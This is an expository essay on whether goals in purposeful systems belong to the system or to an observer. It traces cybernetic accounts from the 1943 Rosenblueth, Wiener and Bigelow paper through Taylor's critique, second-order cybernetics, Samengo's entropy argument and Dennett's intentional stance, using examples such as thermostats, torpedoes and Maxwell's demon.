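# Do goals exist without an observer? Cybernetic and systems-theory accounts of purposeful behaviour

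## Purpose, feedback and the 1943 paper that started the dispute

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The scientists who founded it in the 1940s wanted to explain purposeful behaviour, such as a cat's pursuit of a mouse, without appealing to a mind or supposing that a future event causes a present one (the traditional "final cause"). They explained it by feedback, in which the animal or machine registers how far it is from some condition, the goal, and acts in a way that reduces the difference. Their successors mostly accept this explanation but disagree about whether the goal belongs to the system or to whoever describes the system.

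A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees illustrates the question. Its goal might be a fact about the device, whose parts produce the same result whether or not anyone is home. It might be a fact about the owner, who bought the thermostat, set the dial and would be cold without it. Or it might be a fact about how people describe the device, since one engineer can say that the thermostat aims at 20 degrees while another lists the voltages and temperatures, never mentions an aim, and leaves out nothing that happens. People who hold these different views can agree completely on how the thermostat works, so more detail about the wiring will not obviously decide between them.

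### Once round a feedback loop

An electronic thermostat controls a furnace by comparing two voltages. A sensor on the wall turns the air temperature into one voltage, and the dial, set to 20 degrees, determines the other. A circuit switches the furnace on when the sensor's voltage falls below the dial's. As the air warms, the sensor's voltage rises and the circuit switches the furnace off. If an open window lets in cold air, the furnace runs for longer and the temperature climbs back towards 20 degrees.

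In this loop, the air temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system keeps near a particular value. The cold air from the window is a disturbance, an influence on the controlled variable that does not come from the system's own action. The dial's voltage is a reference signal, a physical signal inside the system that the circuit compares with the sensed value. The reference state is the value of the controlled variable at which the system makes no correction, here 20 degrees, and a visitor with a thermometer could measure it without opening the case. Loop gain is the strength with which the loop amplifies a deviation as it travels round, and a loop with high gain leaves little error.

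This arrangement is an example of negative feedback, in which the effect of a deviation acts to reduce it. In positive feedback, the effect makes the deviation larger. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a book chapter on the history of control devices, gives the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, where each sound goes round the circuit and comes out louder until the system howls.

Negative feedback is much older than electronics. Ktesibios, a mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, used it to keep a steady head of water in a clock, and the tank of a flush toilet works in a similar way. When the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. The incoming water then lifts the float, which shuts the valve. *The Engineering of Purpose* points out that the valve in a sense closes itself, since opening it lets in the water that will shut it. Every step is still an ordinary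 cause that comes before its effect. Sliding the float along its link changes the level at which the water stops, so the tank has a reference state, but it has no second voltage, and nothing in it looks much like a reference signal.

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. The bottom is a stable equilibrium, a state that a system stays in unless disturbed and returns to after a small disturbance. Hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal. If returning to a value is all that the thermostat does, then either the marble has a goal too or the thermostat has none.

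### Three senses of "observer-independent"

An observer here is whoever describes a system by choosing its boundary, variables and level of detail. A goal can be independent of the observer in several senses, and writers on the subject often switch between them. In the existence sense, the goal would exist even if nobody described the system. In the agreement sense, competent investigators using the same procedure would find the same goal. In the description sense, the goal stays the same when someone changes the boundary, variables or level of detail.

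Something can be independent of observers in one of these senses and dependent on them in another. Astronomers with the same star chart agree on which stars belong to Orion, but there would be no constellations without people to group the stars, so a star's membership in Orion is independent in the agreement sense and dependent in the existence sense. A coast would exist without observers, but its length depends on how they measure it. Surveyors who step along it with a one-kilometre ruler will get roughly the same answer as each other, and with a ten-metre ruler they will all get a larger one, because the short ruler follows inlets that the long one skips. The coast's length in kilometres is therefore independent in the agreement sense and dependent in the description sense.

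Whether a thermostat is working depends in the same way on which variable the investigator chooses. If a hot reading lamp stands beside the sensor, the air there stays at 20 degrees while the rest of the room cools to 16. Even if both take accurate readings, an investigator who chose "the temperature of the room" reports that control has failed, and one who chose "the temperature at the sensor" reports that it is working perfectly.

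### Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's definition

The modern argument begins with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", according to Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the path of an enemy aircraft, so that gunners could aim at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The historian Peter Galison (1994) reports in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that visitors in 1942 found its predictions uncanny at one second ahead. But it could predict no more than two seconds ahead, and a shell spent about twenty seconds in the air, so it failed as a weapon. Wiener still valued the device because, as one of the visitors recorded,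 it predicted what an organism would do from the organism's past behaviour, without any study of its structure.

The 1943 essay turns that practice into a method. The investigator takes an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" and examines how its output, any change it produces in the surroundings, relates to its input, any outside event that modifies it. Behaviour is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues set aside the study of what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, which they called functional analysis. The approach is attractive because, if purpose is a matter of outward behaviour, the same analysis applies to a torpedo and a shark, which have almost nothing in common inside.

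"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sorts behaviour by a series of divisions, beginning with the source of energy. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy for the reaction. It is passive when the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. A soaring bird is also passive, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Their central definition counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. They denied that this makes every machine purposeful. A roulette wheel serves its makers by being random. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands move towards no final condition. Someone can fire a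 gun for a purpose, but can equally well fire it at nothing. By contrast, they called a machine such as a torpedo that steers towards its target "intrinsically purposeful". They were separating the goal of a device, such as a thermostat, from its owner's goal, and claiming that some devices have goals of their own.

Purposeful behaviour divides again according to whether signals from the goal modify it along the way. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the movement, so its strike is purposeful but without feedback. The torpedo corrects itself continuously. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour like the torpedo's, in which negative feedback controls the object by the margin of error between its present state and its goal. Teleology in this sense does not require a cause that comes after its effect. They thought philosophers who rejected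 backward causes were right to do so, but should not have rejected purpose as well.

The last divisions concern prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without anticipating where it will go. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, since it can judge only distance by smell. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires foreseeing two paths, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought humans might differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach.

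"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" allows for purposeful behaviour without feedback, but it also states that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, because signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". A frog striking at a fly can satisfy both statements, because it saw the fly before it struck. The paper also describes a machine that someone sets to collide with a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light. This example contradicts the second statement, because no signal from the goal ever reaches the machine. The person who aimed it saw the light, and the purpose seems to be that person's.

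The essay's strongest evidence that feedback explains something is medical. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, move in a very similar way. They show no obvious disorder at rest, but when they carry a glass of water from the table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. An analogy with one kind of clumsiness does not establish the function of a brain region, but unlike most earlier talk of purpose, the suggestion is specific and an experiment could refute it.

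It is also a suggestion about what happens inside the patient. Similarly, they argued that the frog strikes without feedback because nerve impulses would not have time to travel from the retina to the muscles. Their stated method would have called for a different test, such as moving the fly in mid-strike and watching where the tongue goes. So even the method's inventors relied on an animal's internal workings to decide whether it was correcting itself.

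### What "may be interpreted" concedes

Under the definition, behaviour is purposeful if it *may be* interpreted as directed to a goal, and purposeless if it *is not* so interpreted. Both clauses can apply to the same behaviour. If a moth circles a lamp with nobody there to see it, someone could interpret its flight as directed to a goal, but nobody has. Taken literally, the definition makes the flight both purposeful and purposeless.

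In the phrase "may be interpreted", the words "may be" matter more. A book may be readable although nobody ever reads it, because the print is on the page. In the same way, facts about a moth's flight could make it interpretable as goal-directed even if there were no interpreter. On this reading, the definition does not make goals depend on an observer in the existence sense. It does leave them largely dependent on one in the agreement sense, because Rosenblueth and colleagues gave no rule for deciding which interpretations the facts allow. If one person says that a torpedo's goal is to reach the ship, and another says that its goal is to fall silent, which it also does at the end of every successful run, the definition gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

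"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition of purposeful behaviour is vague and largely without operational meaning, since no measurement would settle when it applies, but it keeps the concept because it is useful. It also argues that purpose in voluntary action is "a physiological fact" and not an arbitrary interpretation. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, and the muscle contractions follow without each being chosen separately. When experimenters stimulate the motor regions of the brain, they produce movements but no voluntary act. The paper's explanation is that stimulation triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

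This argument is hard to reconcile with the method, which was supposed to study inputs and outputs and leave internal organisation aside. A person who reaches for a glass does not learn what the reaching is for by watching the arm, and a physiological fact is a fact about internal organisation. If human purpose is a physiological fact, the natural next step is to look for the corresponding fact in the torpedo, and it will be somewhere in the torpedo's circuits.

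"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also uses negative feedback to make the idea of purpose more precise. This helps more than its other source of precision, because it rules out the clock and the roulette wheel on grounds that anyone can check. But the paper defines the error that controls the behaviour as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Somebody has to specify that final state before there can be an error.

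Rosenblueth and colleagues openly conceded that the observer chooses how to describe behaviour. They admitted that each of their divisions picks out one feature arbitrarily because it seems interesting, and that one could just as well sort behaviour into linear and non-linear, or continuous and discontinuous. This admission is less damaging than it sounds, because choosing a feature to sort by does not create that feature. Books have heights whether a librarian shelves them by height or by subject. Rosenblueth and colleagues should have worried instead about an earlier choice, in which the investigator separates the object from its surroundings and so decides what will count as an input.

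### Taylor's objections and the reply

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had already made the ideas of the 1943 essay famous when Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, criticised the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

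Taylor's main complaint was that the definition covers nearly everything. In one example reported by Galison, a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve counts as purposeful because it has reached a final condition in a definite correlation with another event. So does a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, and a lead weight on the rim would turn a wheel into a purposeful machine. Taylor thought even the guided missile was less special when compared with a missile sliding along a taut wire fixed to the target, which also stays on course and arrives. On this view, calling a missile "target-seeking" was a metaphor. Taylor also made smaller objections: since behaviour is any change with respect to surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it, and the essay does not define "correlation".

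Rosenblueth and Wiener answered, in Galison's account, that the weighted wheel and the magnetic compass are passive, while the guided missile is active. This excludes the wheel, which returns after a push using only the energy of the push and the pull of gravity, and the brick, which also supplies no energy of its own. It also gives a first reason for treating a thermostat differently from a marble in a bowl. But it doesn't exclude the clock, which runs on its own spring or battery and is as active as anything in the original scheme. To exclude the clock, the definition must also require feedback, which the clock lacks. If its hands are set an hour forward, no mechanism ensures that it still breaks down at midnight. A definition that requires both energy and feedback is much narrower than "may be interpreted", and Taylor's easy counterexamples do not meet it.

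The missile on the wire is a better example than the others because its engine makes it active. When it drifts sideways, the stretched wire pulls it back. One can answer that the engine does not power the correction. The 1943 definition concerns the source of the energy for "a given specific reaction", and for the sideways reaction that source is the wire. This seems right, but it depends on treating the wire as outside the system. If the system includes both the missile and the wire, it corrects itself.

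Energy was in any case an odd thing for the founders of cybernetics to rely on. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and one of the founders, recalled in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that the problem had come to be about signals in closed paths, and that energy was immaterial to it. According to Galison, the reply also contrasted causal accounts that work equally well backwards in time with accounts that run only one way, like the aircraft predictor's forecasts from a record of past flight. This contrast does not separate the cases, because the weighted wheel comes to rest only through friction, which also runs only one way.

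Taylor also objected that people pursue things that do not exist. A prospector may dig all summer for gold in a hill that contains none. The 1943 definition requires a correlation with another object and signals from the goal, and neither is possible if there is no gold. This objection is decisive against the definition as written, but it has less force against mechanistic accounts in general. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already proposed in 1917 to study purpose "as an objective phenomenon", and provisionally defined it as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. A prospector can expect gold where there is none. Similarly, if a thermostat is set to 35 degrees in a house with a feeble furnace, the furnace runs all night because of the setting, even though the room will never reach that temperature.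 The prospector remains the harder case, since 35 degrees is at least a value of something that the sensor measures. The objection shows that the goal must be located somewhere other than in the object pursued.

The examples reflected a disagreement about what the word "purpose" means. Taylor held that intentions and desires are as real as any movement, and that science may not ignore them just because it cannot use them. Galison quotes Taylor as writing that redefining purpose as self-correction was like exchanging the plus sign for the multiplication sign: "entirely correct, but scarcely significant." *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being drove the car or mechanical sense organs and controls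 guided it. They held that whether machines are or can be like men is irrelevant to science, and that humans do not differ from machines as objects of scientific enquiry.

They have a point about the chase itself, because the same account explains how either car stays behind the man when he swerves. But a human driver who sees that it is the wrong man may brake, and explaining that requires mentioning what the driver believed and wanted. Taylor's objection stands if the aim was to say what people ordinarily mean by purpose. If the aim was instead to find a way in which cats, torpedoes and thermostats differ from bricks, a new definition is significant when it tells us something we did not know, and the case of the cerebellar patient suggests that this one could.

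### What survived the rejoinder

In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted that his original criticism had offered no alternative account of purpose, and he supplied one. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and believes, perhaps tacitly, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. A man whose chair collapses under him, for example, believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This account easily covers the prospector, but it means that a thermostat has a goal only figuratively, unless we are willing to credit thermostats with tacit beliefs. It also does not explain how anyone could tell from outside whether an amoeba has such beliefs.

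The more lasting part of the rejoinder was about how to identify the goal. Any process ends in some state, and most end in many at once. A torpedo that hits its ship has also stopped moving, made a noise and destroyed itself. Taylor argued that when we select the collision as the goal, we tacitly rely on what the torpedo's builders wanted. Rosenblueth and Wiener could not answer this with the definition they were defending, because a definition based on final conditions gives no way to choose among them.

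Taylor had tried to describe feedback without the word "goal". In Taylor's paraphrase, an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it "to oppose whatever it is doing". This is inadequate because it also fits the hydraulic arm on a heavy door, which opposes whatever the door is doing but will leave it at any angle. A thermostat keeps the furnace on while the room is below one particular temperature and off while the room is above it, and describing how it differs from the door arm requires mentioning that temperature. The way a feedback system responds therefore depends on a particular value of a particular variable, which is not true of the door or the stopped clock.

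An onlooker can easily miss whether feedback is guiding a system. If nobody opens a window and the weather is mild, a room with a thermostat and a room without one may give identical temperature records. A torpedo that runs straight into a stationary ship looks the same whether it steered or was merely well aimed. Someone who only watches what systems do and where they end up will find several goals that fit the record equally well, along with the possibility that there was no goal. The 1943 method allowed experiments, since an experimenter can change a system's inputs, but the definition of purpose made no use of them.

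Later writers gave up different parts of the original position. Second-order cyberneticians, who include the observer in what they explain, took the phrase "may be interpreted" literally and treated a goal as something an observer ascribes. Others dropped the interpreter and looked for goals in a system's dynamics, among the states it returns to from many different starting points. William Powers, who in 1978 listed the 1943 paper among earlier attempts to deal with inner purposes, examined the internal mechanism that the paper had left out and identified the goal with the reference signal there. Some biologists and philosophers came to think that the thermostat had been a misleading example from the start, because an organism dies if it fails to regulate itself, while nothing happens to a thermostat when the room gets cold.

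## The view that observers ascribe goals

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought that a full account of how a living cell works would contain no goals. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they called living things "purposeless systems", even though cells regulate themselves. They held that purpose belongs to an observer's account of a cell, not to the cell itself.

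Maturana and Varela's argument depends on their definition of a system's organisation as the set of relations among its parts that makes it the kind of system it is. A steel pump and a plastic pump may have the same organisation. A description of an organisation lists how the parts act on one another, and it includes no aims. An observer introduces purpose by considering the system together with something larger. A physiologist can see both a heart and the body whose blood it moves, and connects the two by saying that the heart is for pumping blood. But the heart muscle contracts because of what happens at its own membranes. Maturana and Varela concluded that purposes and functions explain nothing about how a system works, because they do not refer to any process in it.

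They thought people talk about purposes anyway because it saves effort. Someone who hears that a machine is for opening tins can imagine most of the machine without a diagram. Similarly, someone who says that an acorn is growing in order to become an oak is thinking of both the acorn and the oak, though only the acorn exists yet. Given a wide enough context, an observer can describe any system with a predictable course as having a purpose.

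Maturana and Varela thought that some features of a cell do not depend on observers. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network going and mark its boundary. A cell produces itself, so it has an identity of its own, whereas a car produces something other than itself, and an observer decides what counts as its inputs and outputs. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, illustrates this in the book's preface. Normally, water for the radiator is an input to a car and movement is its output. But when two men push a car with a flat battery up to another car, start it with leads and run the engine in neutral, movement becomes an input and hot water an output.

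On this view, a cell exists independently of observers, but its goals do not. Yet Maturana and Varela also wrote that a living system, in maintaining its organisation, specifies the values around which it holds its variables. Those values are reference states that no observer had to supply. Maturana and Varela could answer that a value to which something returns is not yet an aim. Beer's preface takes this position, describing purpose as "a mental construct imported by the observer" to explain what is really a kind of equilibrium. Part of the dispute is therefore about which facts should be called goals. Varela later changed his mind and credited organisms with purposes of their own.

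### Putting the observer inside the system

Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who did most to found second-order cybernetics, began his address *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979) by quoting Maturana, "Anything said is said by an observer." He granted that this was a tautology but thought a good deal followed from it. Scientists try to keep the observer's properties out of their descriptions, and von Foerster called this ideal nonsensical because nobody could describe anything without properties such as senses and a language. He compared the properties we find in objects to obscenity. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X but very little about the painting.

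Von Foerster distinguished first-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems. He cited a parallel distinction by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask between an observer who stipulates the purpose of the system under study and one who enters the system and stipulates his or her own purpose. Von Foerster wanted the second kind of stipulation partly for moral reasons. He argued that if people do not state their own purposes, somebody else will assign purposes to them, and they can then excuse themselves by saying that they only obeyed orders.

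Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, applied this approach to the thermostat. Engineers usually say that the switch on the wall controls the boiler. But heat from the boiler turns the switch on and off, so one could equally say that the boiler controls the switch. Glanville concluded that neither is the controller and that control lies between them. He was right that the causes run in a circle, but the two directions of influence differ. Turning the dial from 20 degrees to 23 makes the room warm up to 23, whereas warming the room to 23 with a fan heater leaves the dial at 20.

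Glanville argued that goals appear only in first-order descriptions, where the observer stands outside the system. Someone on the shore who watches a ship steer for a port sees the two as separate and generates a sense of purpose by connecting them. In second-order cybernetics, the observer is inside the system and changes with it, so the separation that made the goal visible is gone. Glanville added in a note that this neither confirms nor rules out a goal, and shows only that we can never know whether there is one.

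That conclusion is weaker than Maturana and Varela's, since it limits what observers can know and leaves open what goals, if any, the system has. It still seems too strong. A passenger on the ship moves with every change of course but can still work out which port the captain is heading for by noticing how the helmsman corrects for the wind. Being inside a system can make its goal harder to identify, but Glanville does not show that it makes the goal impossible to identify.

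### Purposes for, in and of a device

Pask also supplied terms for distinguishing the thermostat owner's purpose from the thermostat's. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a philosopher and psychologist, explains them in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) with the example of a cigarette lighter. Someone who is tired of buying matches designs a device to light cigarettes. Lighting cigarettes is the purpose *for* the lighter before it exists, and the purpose *in* the lighter once it is built. If archaeologists dig it up centuries later and find that it makes a flame, they may call this the purpose *of* the object, meaning a purpose in their description of it. Von Glasersfeld thought biologists could safely speak of an organ's purpose in the archaeologists' sense, as long as they did not assume that someone had designed the organ.

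In the same vocabulary, 20 degrees is the purpose in the thermostat because its owner set the dial there. A magnetic compass also has a purpose in it, to indicate north, and von Glasersfeld said this holds however the compass does it. So a purpose in a device, in Pask's sense, is what a designer or user wanted from it, and need not involve feedback. The concept therefore cannot be used to distinguish thermostats from compasses.

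Organisms have no designer and no dial for someone to set, so von Glasersfeld needed a different account of their goals. A toddler who has touched a hot stove avoids it afterwards. Behaviourist psychologists, who explained behaviour by its past consequences, would say that the toddler repeats what works. Von Glasersfeld pointed out that nothing "works" unless the toddler prefers not being burned. Similarly, people jog for their health because they remember, or have come to believe, that jogging makes people healthier. They act on a present representation of a past connection between cause and effect, so no future event has to act on the present. This account places the goal in the organism, which is unexpected from a writer who held that knowledge organises experience rather than copying an independent world.

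Von Glasersfeld's constructivism also applies to what an organism's goal is about. In *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality* (1979), John Richards and von Glasersfeld adopted William Powers's model, in which a goal is a reference signal that the nervous system compares with a sensory signal. They considered an observer watching a frog. The observer picks the frog out from its background and sees it interacting with an environment, but the frog has only its own neural signals and cannot compare them with whatever caused them. So if the observer says that the frog is trying to catch a fly, "fly" names something in the observer's experience, while all that happens in the frog is that one signal comes to match another.

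The view that observers ascribe goals may be most defensible if it holds that the observer only describes what a system's reference signal stands for, because the system can then contain that signal without anyone having ascribed it.

### Samengo's argument from entropy

The physicist Samengo (2017) made a different argument, based on physics, in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. It begins from the fact that a system with a goal can reach it from many starting points. A self-driving car, for example, can get to the same car park from anywhere in the city. A single journey would not show that the car has a goal, since every car ends up somewhere, but many journeys from different places that end in the same few places would be a sign of one.

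Entropy measures this narrowing. If a system is equally likely to be in any of N states, its entropy is log₂ N bits, which is the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state it is in. When many starting states lead to few final states, the entropy falls. Samengo also argued the converse, that wherever a system's entropy falls, an observer can pick out the small set of final states and call it the goal.

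The fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present determines the past as well as the future. Two different complete states of the universe can therefore never converge on the same state, because that state would not determine which of them came before it. Convergence appears only when an observer leaves something out, by ignoring fine detail or considering only part of the universe.

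Samengo illustrated this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Suppose there are three molecules, each equally likely to start on either side. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When the demon has finished, all three molecules are on the left. Only one arrangement is now possible, so the entropy is log₂ 1 = 0. Someone who watches only the gas will see it reach the same state from all eight starts, and might say that it wants to shrink into the left chamber.

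To work the door, the demon has to record where each molecule was. Its memory starts blank, which is one possible state, or 0 bits. If it writes 0 for each molecule that began on the left and 1 for each that began on the right, its memory ends in one of eight possible states, such as 000 or 101, depending on how the gas began, and eight possible states amount to 3 bits.

| What the observer includes | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end |
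|---|---|---|
| The gas | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| The demon's memory | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| The gas and the memory | 3 bits | 3 bits |

If the system includes the demon, its eight starting states lead to eight different end states. Anyone who read the demon's memory could work out the gas's exact starting state, so the states have not converged and there is no goal to ascribe.

The demon could wipe its memory, but this takes energy and only moves the record into the surroundings as heat. Samengo concluded that anything that reaches goals repeatedly must take in order and get rid of disorder, as an animal takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. The observer then draws the system's boundary to exclude the waste. For example, we count what grows every spring as the plant and leave out the dead leaves on the ground in autumn. Samengo argued that the parts of a system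 know nothing about what to do, and that only observers have this knowledge.

Samengo's converse makes goals very common. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends at the bottom, while friction carries away the information about where it started as heat. A cup of tea ends at room temperature however hot it was. Samengo accepted that even a trivial fall in entropy is enough for an observer to ascribe a goal, but explained that people usually speak of purpose only when the source of the order is hidden or too hard to keep track of. Someone who could not see the demon could usefully say that the gas wants to shrink. If the demon stopped working two days a week, that description would fail on those days, and the observer would need a better one.

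The argument shows that the fall in entropy is relative to a choice of system, but not that it needs an observer. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, the passenger's speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground, and both figures would be correct even if nobody measured them. In the same way, the entropy of the gas falls by 3 bits, the entropy of the gas and memory together does not fall, and both are facts about the box. The goal depends on the observer in the description sense, because it disappears when the boundary moves. It is independent in the agreement sense, because everyone who considers the gas alone gets 3 bits. Nothing in the calculation makes it dependent in the existence sense.

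Samengo came close to granting this, writing "Merits are shared, I believe" about whether the growing sophistication of living things is due to the observer or the world. The tree of life grows whether or not anyone interprets it, and observers are needed only to divide it into agents and judge how sophisticated they are. The world's share is considerable because when one process keeps producing similar results, such as copies of a DNA molecule, another process can use them as ordered material, which is how simple agents lead to complex ones. Samengo nevertheless concluded that purposeful agents are a mental construct of observers, but the physics supports this conclusion less well than it supports the view that merits are shared.

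### Dennett's middle position

In *True Believers* (1981), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set on its dial. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player who expects a computer to save its rook is taking this stance.

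People may take this stance towards anything. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it will not move is correct, but everyone knew that already, so the stance adds nothing. With people, animals and chess computers, it gives predictions that we could not practically get any other way. Dennett's central claim is that people are free to adopt the stance, but the facts about how well it succeeds are "perfectly objective".

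One objection is that success depends on how clever the predictor is. Dennett considered Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone and so have no need of beliefs or goals. In one example, a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating details such as how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. If the Martian knows nothing of goals, the human's success seems magical to it because it can't see how the human made the prediction without those calculations.

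Dennett argued that this Martian has missed something real. A stockbroker could order 500 shares with many different movements of the fingers or voice, all of which would have the same effect on the market. Someone who predicts only the actual movements does not know this. The example is also a reply to Maturana and Varela's claim that purposes explain nothing because they do not identify a process in the system. Their own notion of organisation specifies no particular component either, since many different materials can realise it, yet they did not think this made organisation a feature of the description.

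Dennett's criterion for an intentional system changed over time. In a passage that the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts some computers as intentional systems because we can predict them "most efficiently" by taking the intentional stance, and leaves aside whether they really have beliefs. The most efficient way for a person to predict a system may not be the most efficient for a Martian. Dennett later looked for a standard that does not depend on who is predicting.

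In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make a series of bars. A printer has then changed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, giving the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer.

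Information theory shows how the pattern fades as errors increase. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits. If one in four is wrong, it needs about 730, which still leaves 170 bits for stating the rule. If half are wrong, it needs all 900 bits, and the pattern is gone because the rule gives no information about whether a given dot is black. This calculation does not depend on anyone's eyesight or interests. If someone converted the same data into a string of letters and digits, people would no longer notice the bars, but the short description would still exist.

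This standard helps with a problem that Richard Taylor raised in 1950. A torpedo that hits a ship also falls silent, so an observer needs a reason to call hitting the ship its goal, rather than silence. Over many runs, "it steers for the ship" predicts that the torpedo will turn left when the ship does, which allows a shorter record of its movements, while "it seeks silence" predicts none of those turns. The goal of reaching the ship therefore corresponds to a pattern in the data that the goal of silence misses, and an observer can find that pattern without consulting the torpedo's builders.

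Dennett thought that two different accounts of a person's beliefs and desires may predict behaviour equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which is correct. For a thermostat, many interpretations fit equally well. If an engineer connected the same control circuit to a float and a valve, it would regulate the water level in a tank, so nothing inside the circuit makes its goal a *temperature*. This agrees with what Richards and von Glasersfeld said about the frog. But Dennett added that fewer interpretations fit as a system gains connections with the world. A thermostat that could also detect people shivering, look up the weather and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer would be very hard to use for anything except heating a room.

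Dennett's position still lets the observer choose the data. A description can be called shorter only in comparison with a particular list of data, and the observer has to decide that the list will include the positions of the torpedo and the ship but not, say, the temperature of the sea. Once the data are chosen, whether they contain a pattern does not depend on the observer.

### Does every description's having a describer make goals subjective?

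Von Foerster drew a conclusion about what speakers describe from the fact that every statement has a speaker, but the conclusion does not follow. A mapmaker chooses which rivers to show and in what colour, but the rivers exist without the map. If the fact that every statement has a speaker were enough to show that goals belong to observers, it would show the same of voltages, membranes and molecules, because people describe those too.

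Von Foerster might have welcomed that result, since he rejected objectivity in general. Maturana and Varela could not, because they needed to distinguish an organisation that belongs to the cell from a purpose that belongs to the observer. A statement that is true of every description cannot establish that distinction, so they needed their separate argument that purposes do not refer to any process in the system. That argument is open to Dennett's reply.

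The comparison with obscenity also fails for simple control systems. No experiment on a painting will settle a disagreement about whether it is obscene. But if one visitor says that a thermostat is holding the room at 20 degrees and another says 25, they can test this by opening a window and reading a thermometer. The result is evidence about the thermostat, not about the visitors. The comparison works better when people disagree about whether to call the 20 degrees a goal, because a thermometer reading cannot settle that.

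### Who ascribes goals to the observer?

Observers have goals too. People describe things to predict them, fix them or win an argument, and Samengo held that recognising goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed. If a goal exists only when an observer ascribes it, a second observer must ascribe the first observer's goal, a third must ascribe the second's, and so on without end, so no goal could ever exist.

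In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster said that cyberneticians who enter their own domain must account for their own activity. In 1979 he reported that the main tools for a theory of the observer already existed: a calculus of infinite recursion and a calculus of self-reference. These tools show that endless recursion can be harmless. For example, repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians brings any starting number towards about 0.739. But this example requires a working calculator, and a consistent mathematics of self-reference likewise removes the threat of paradox without explaining how a system that ascribes goals comes to exist.

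Maturana (1970) replied more directly in *Biology of Cognition* that the observer is a living system, that whatever applies to living systems applies to the observer, and that an observer can address himself. The next observer in the chain can therefore be the same observer. Combined with the later claim that living systems are purposeless, this suggests that the regress can be stopped by denying that an observer must have a goal to ascribe one. Certain organisms describe things because of how their nervous systems work, and biologists can explain this without mentioning purposes. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, attempts part of this explanation by treating human learning as the extraction of Dennett's patterns from sensory data.

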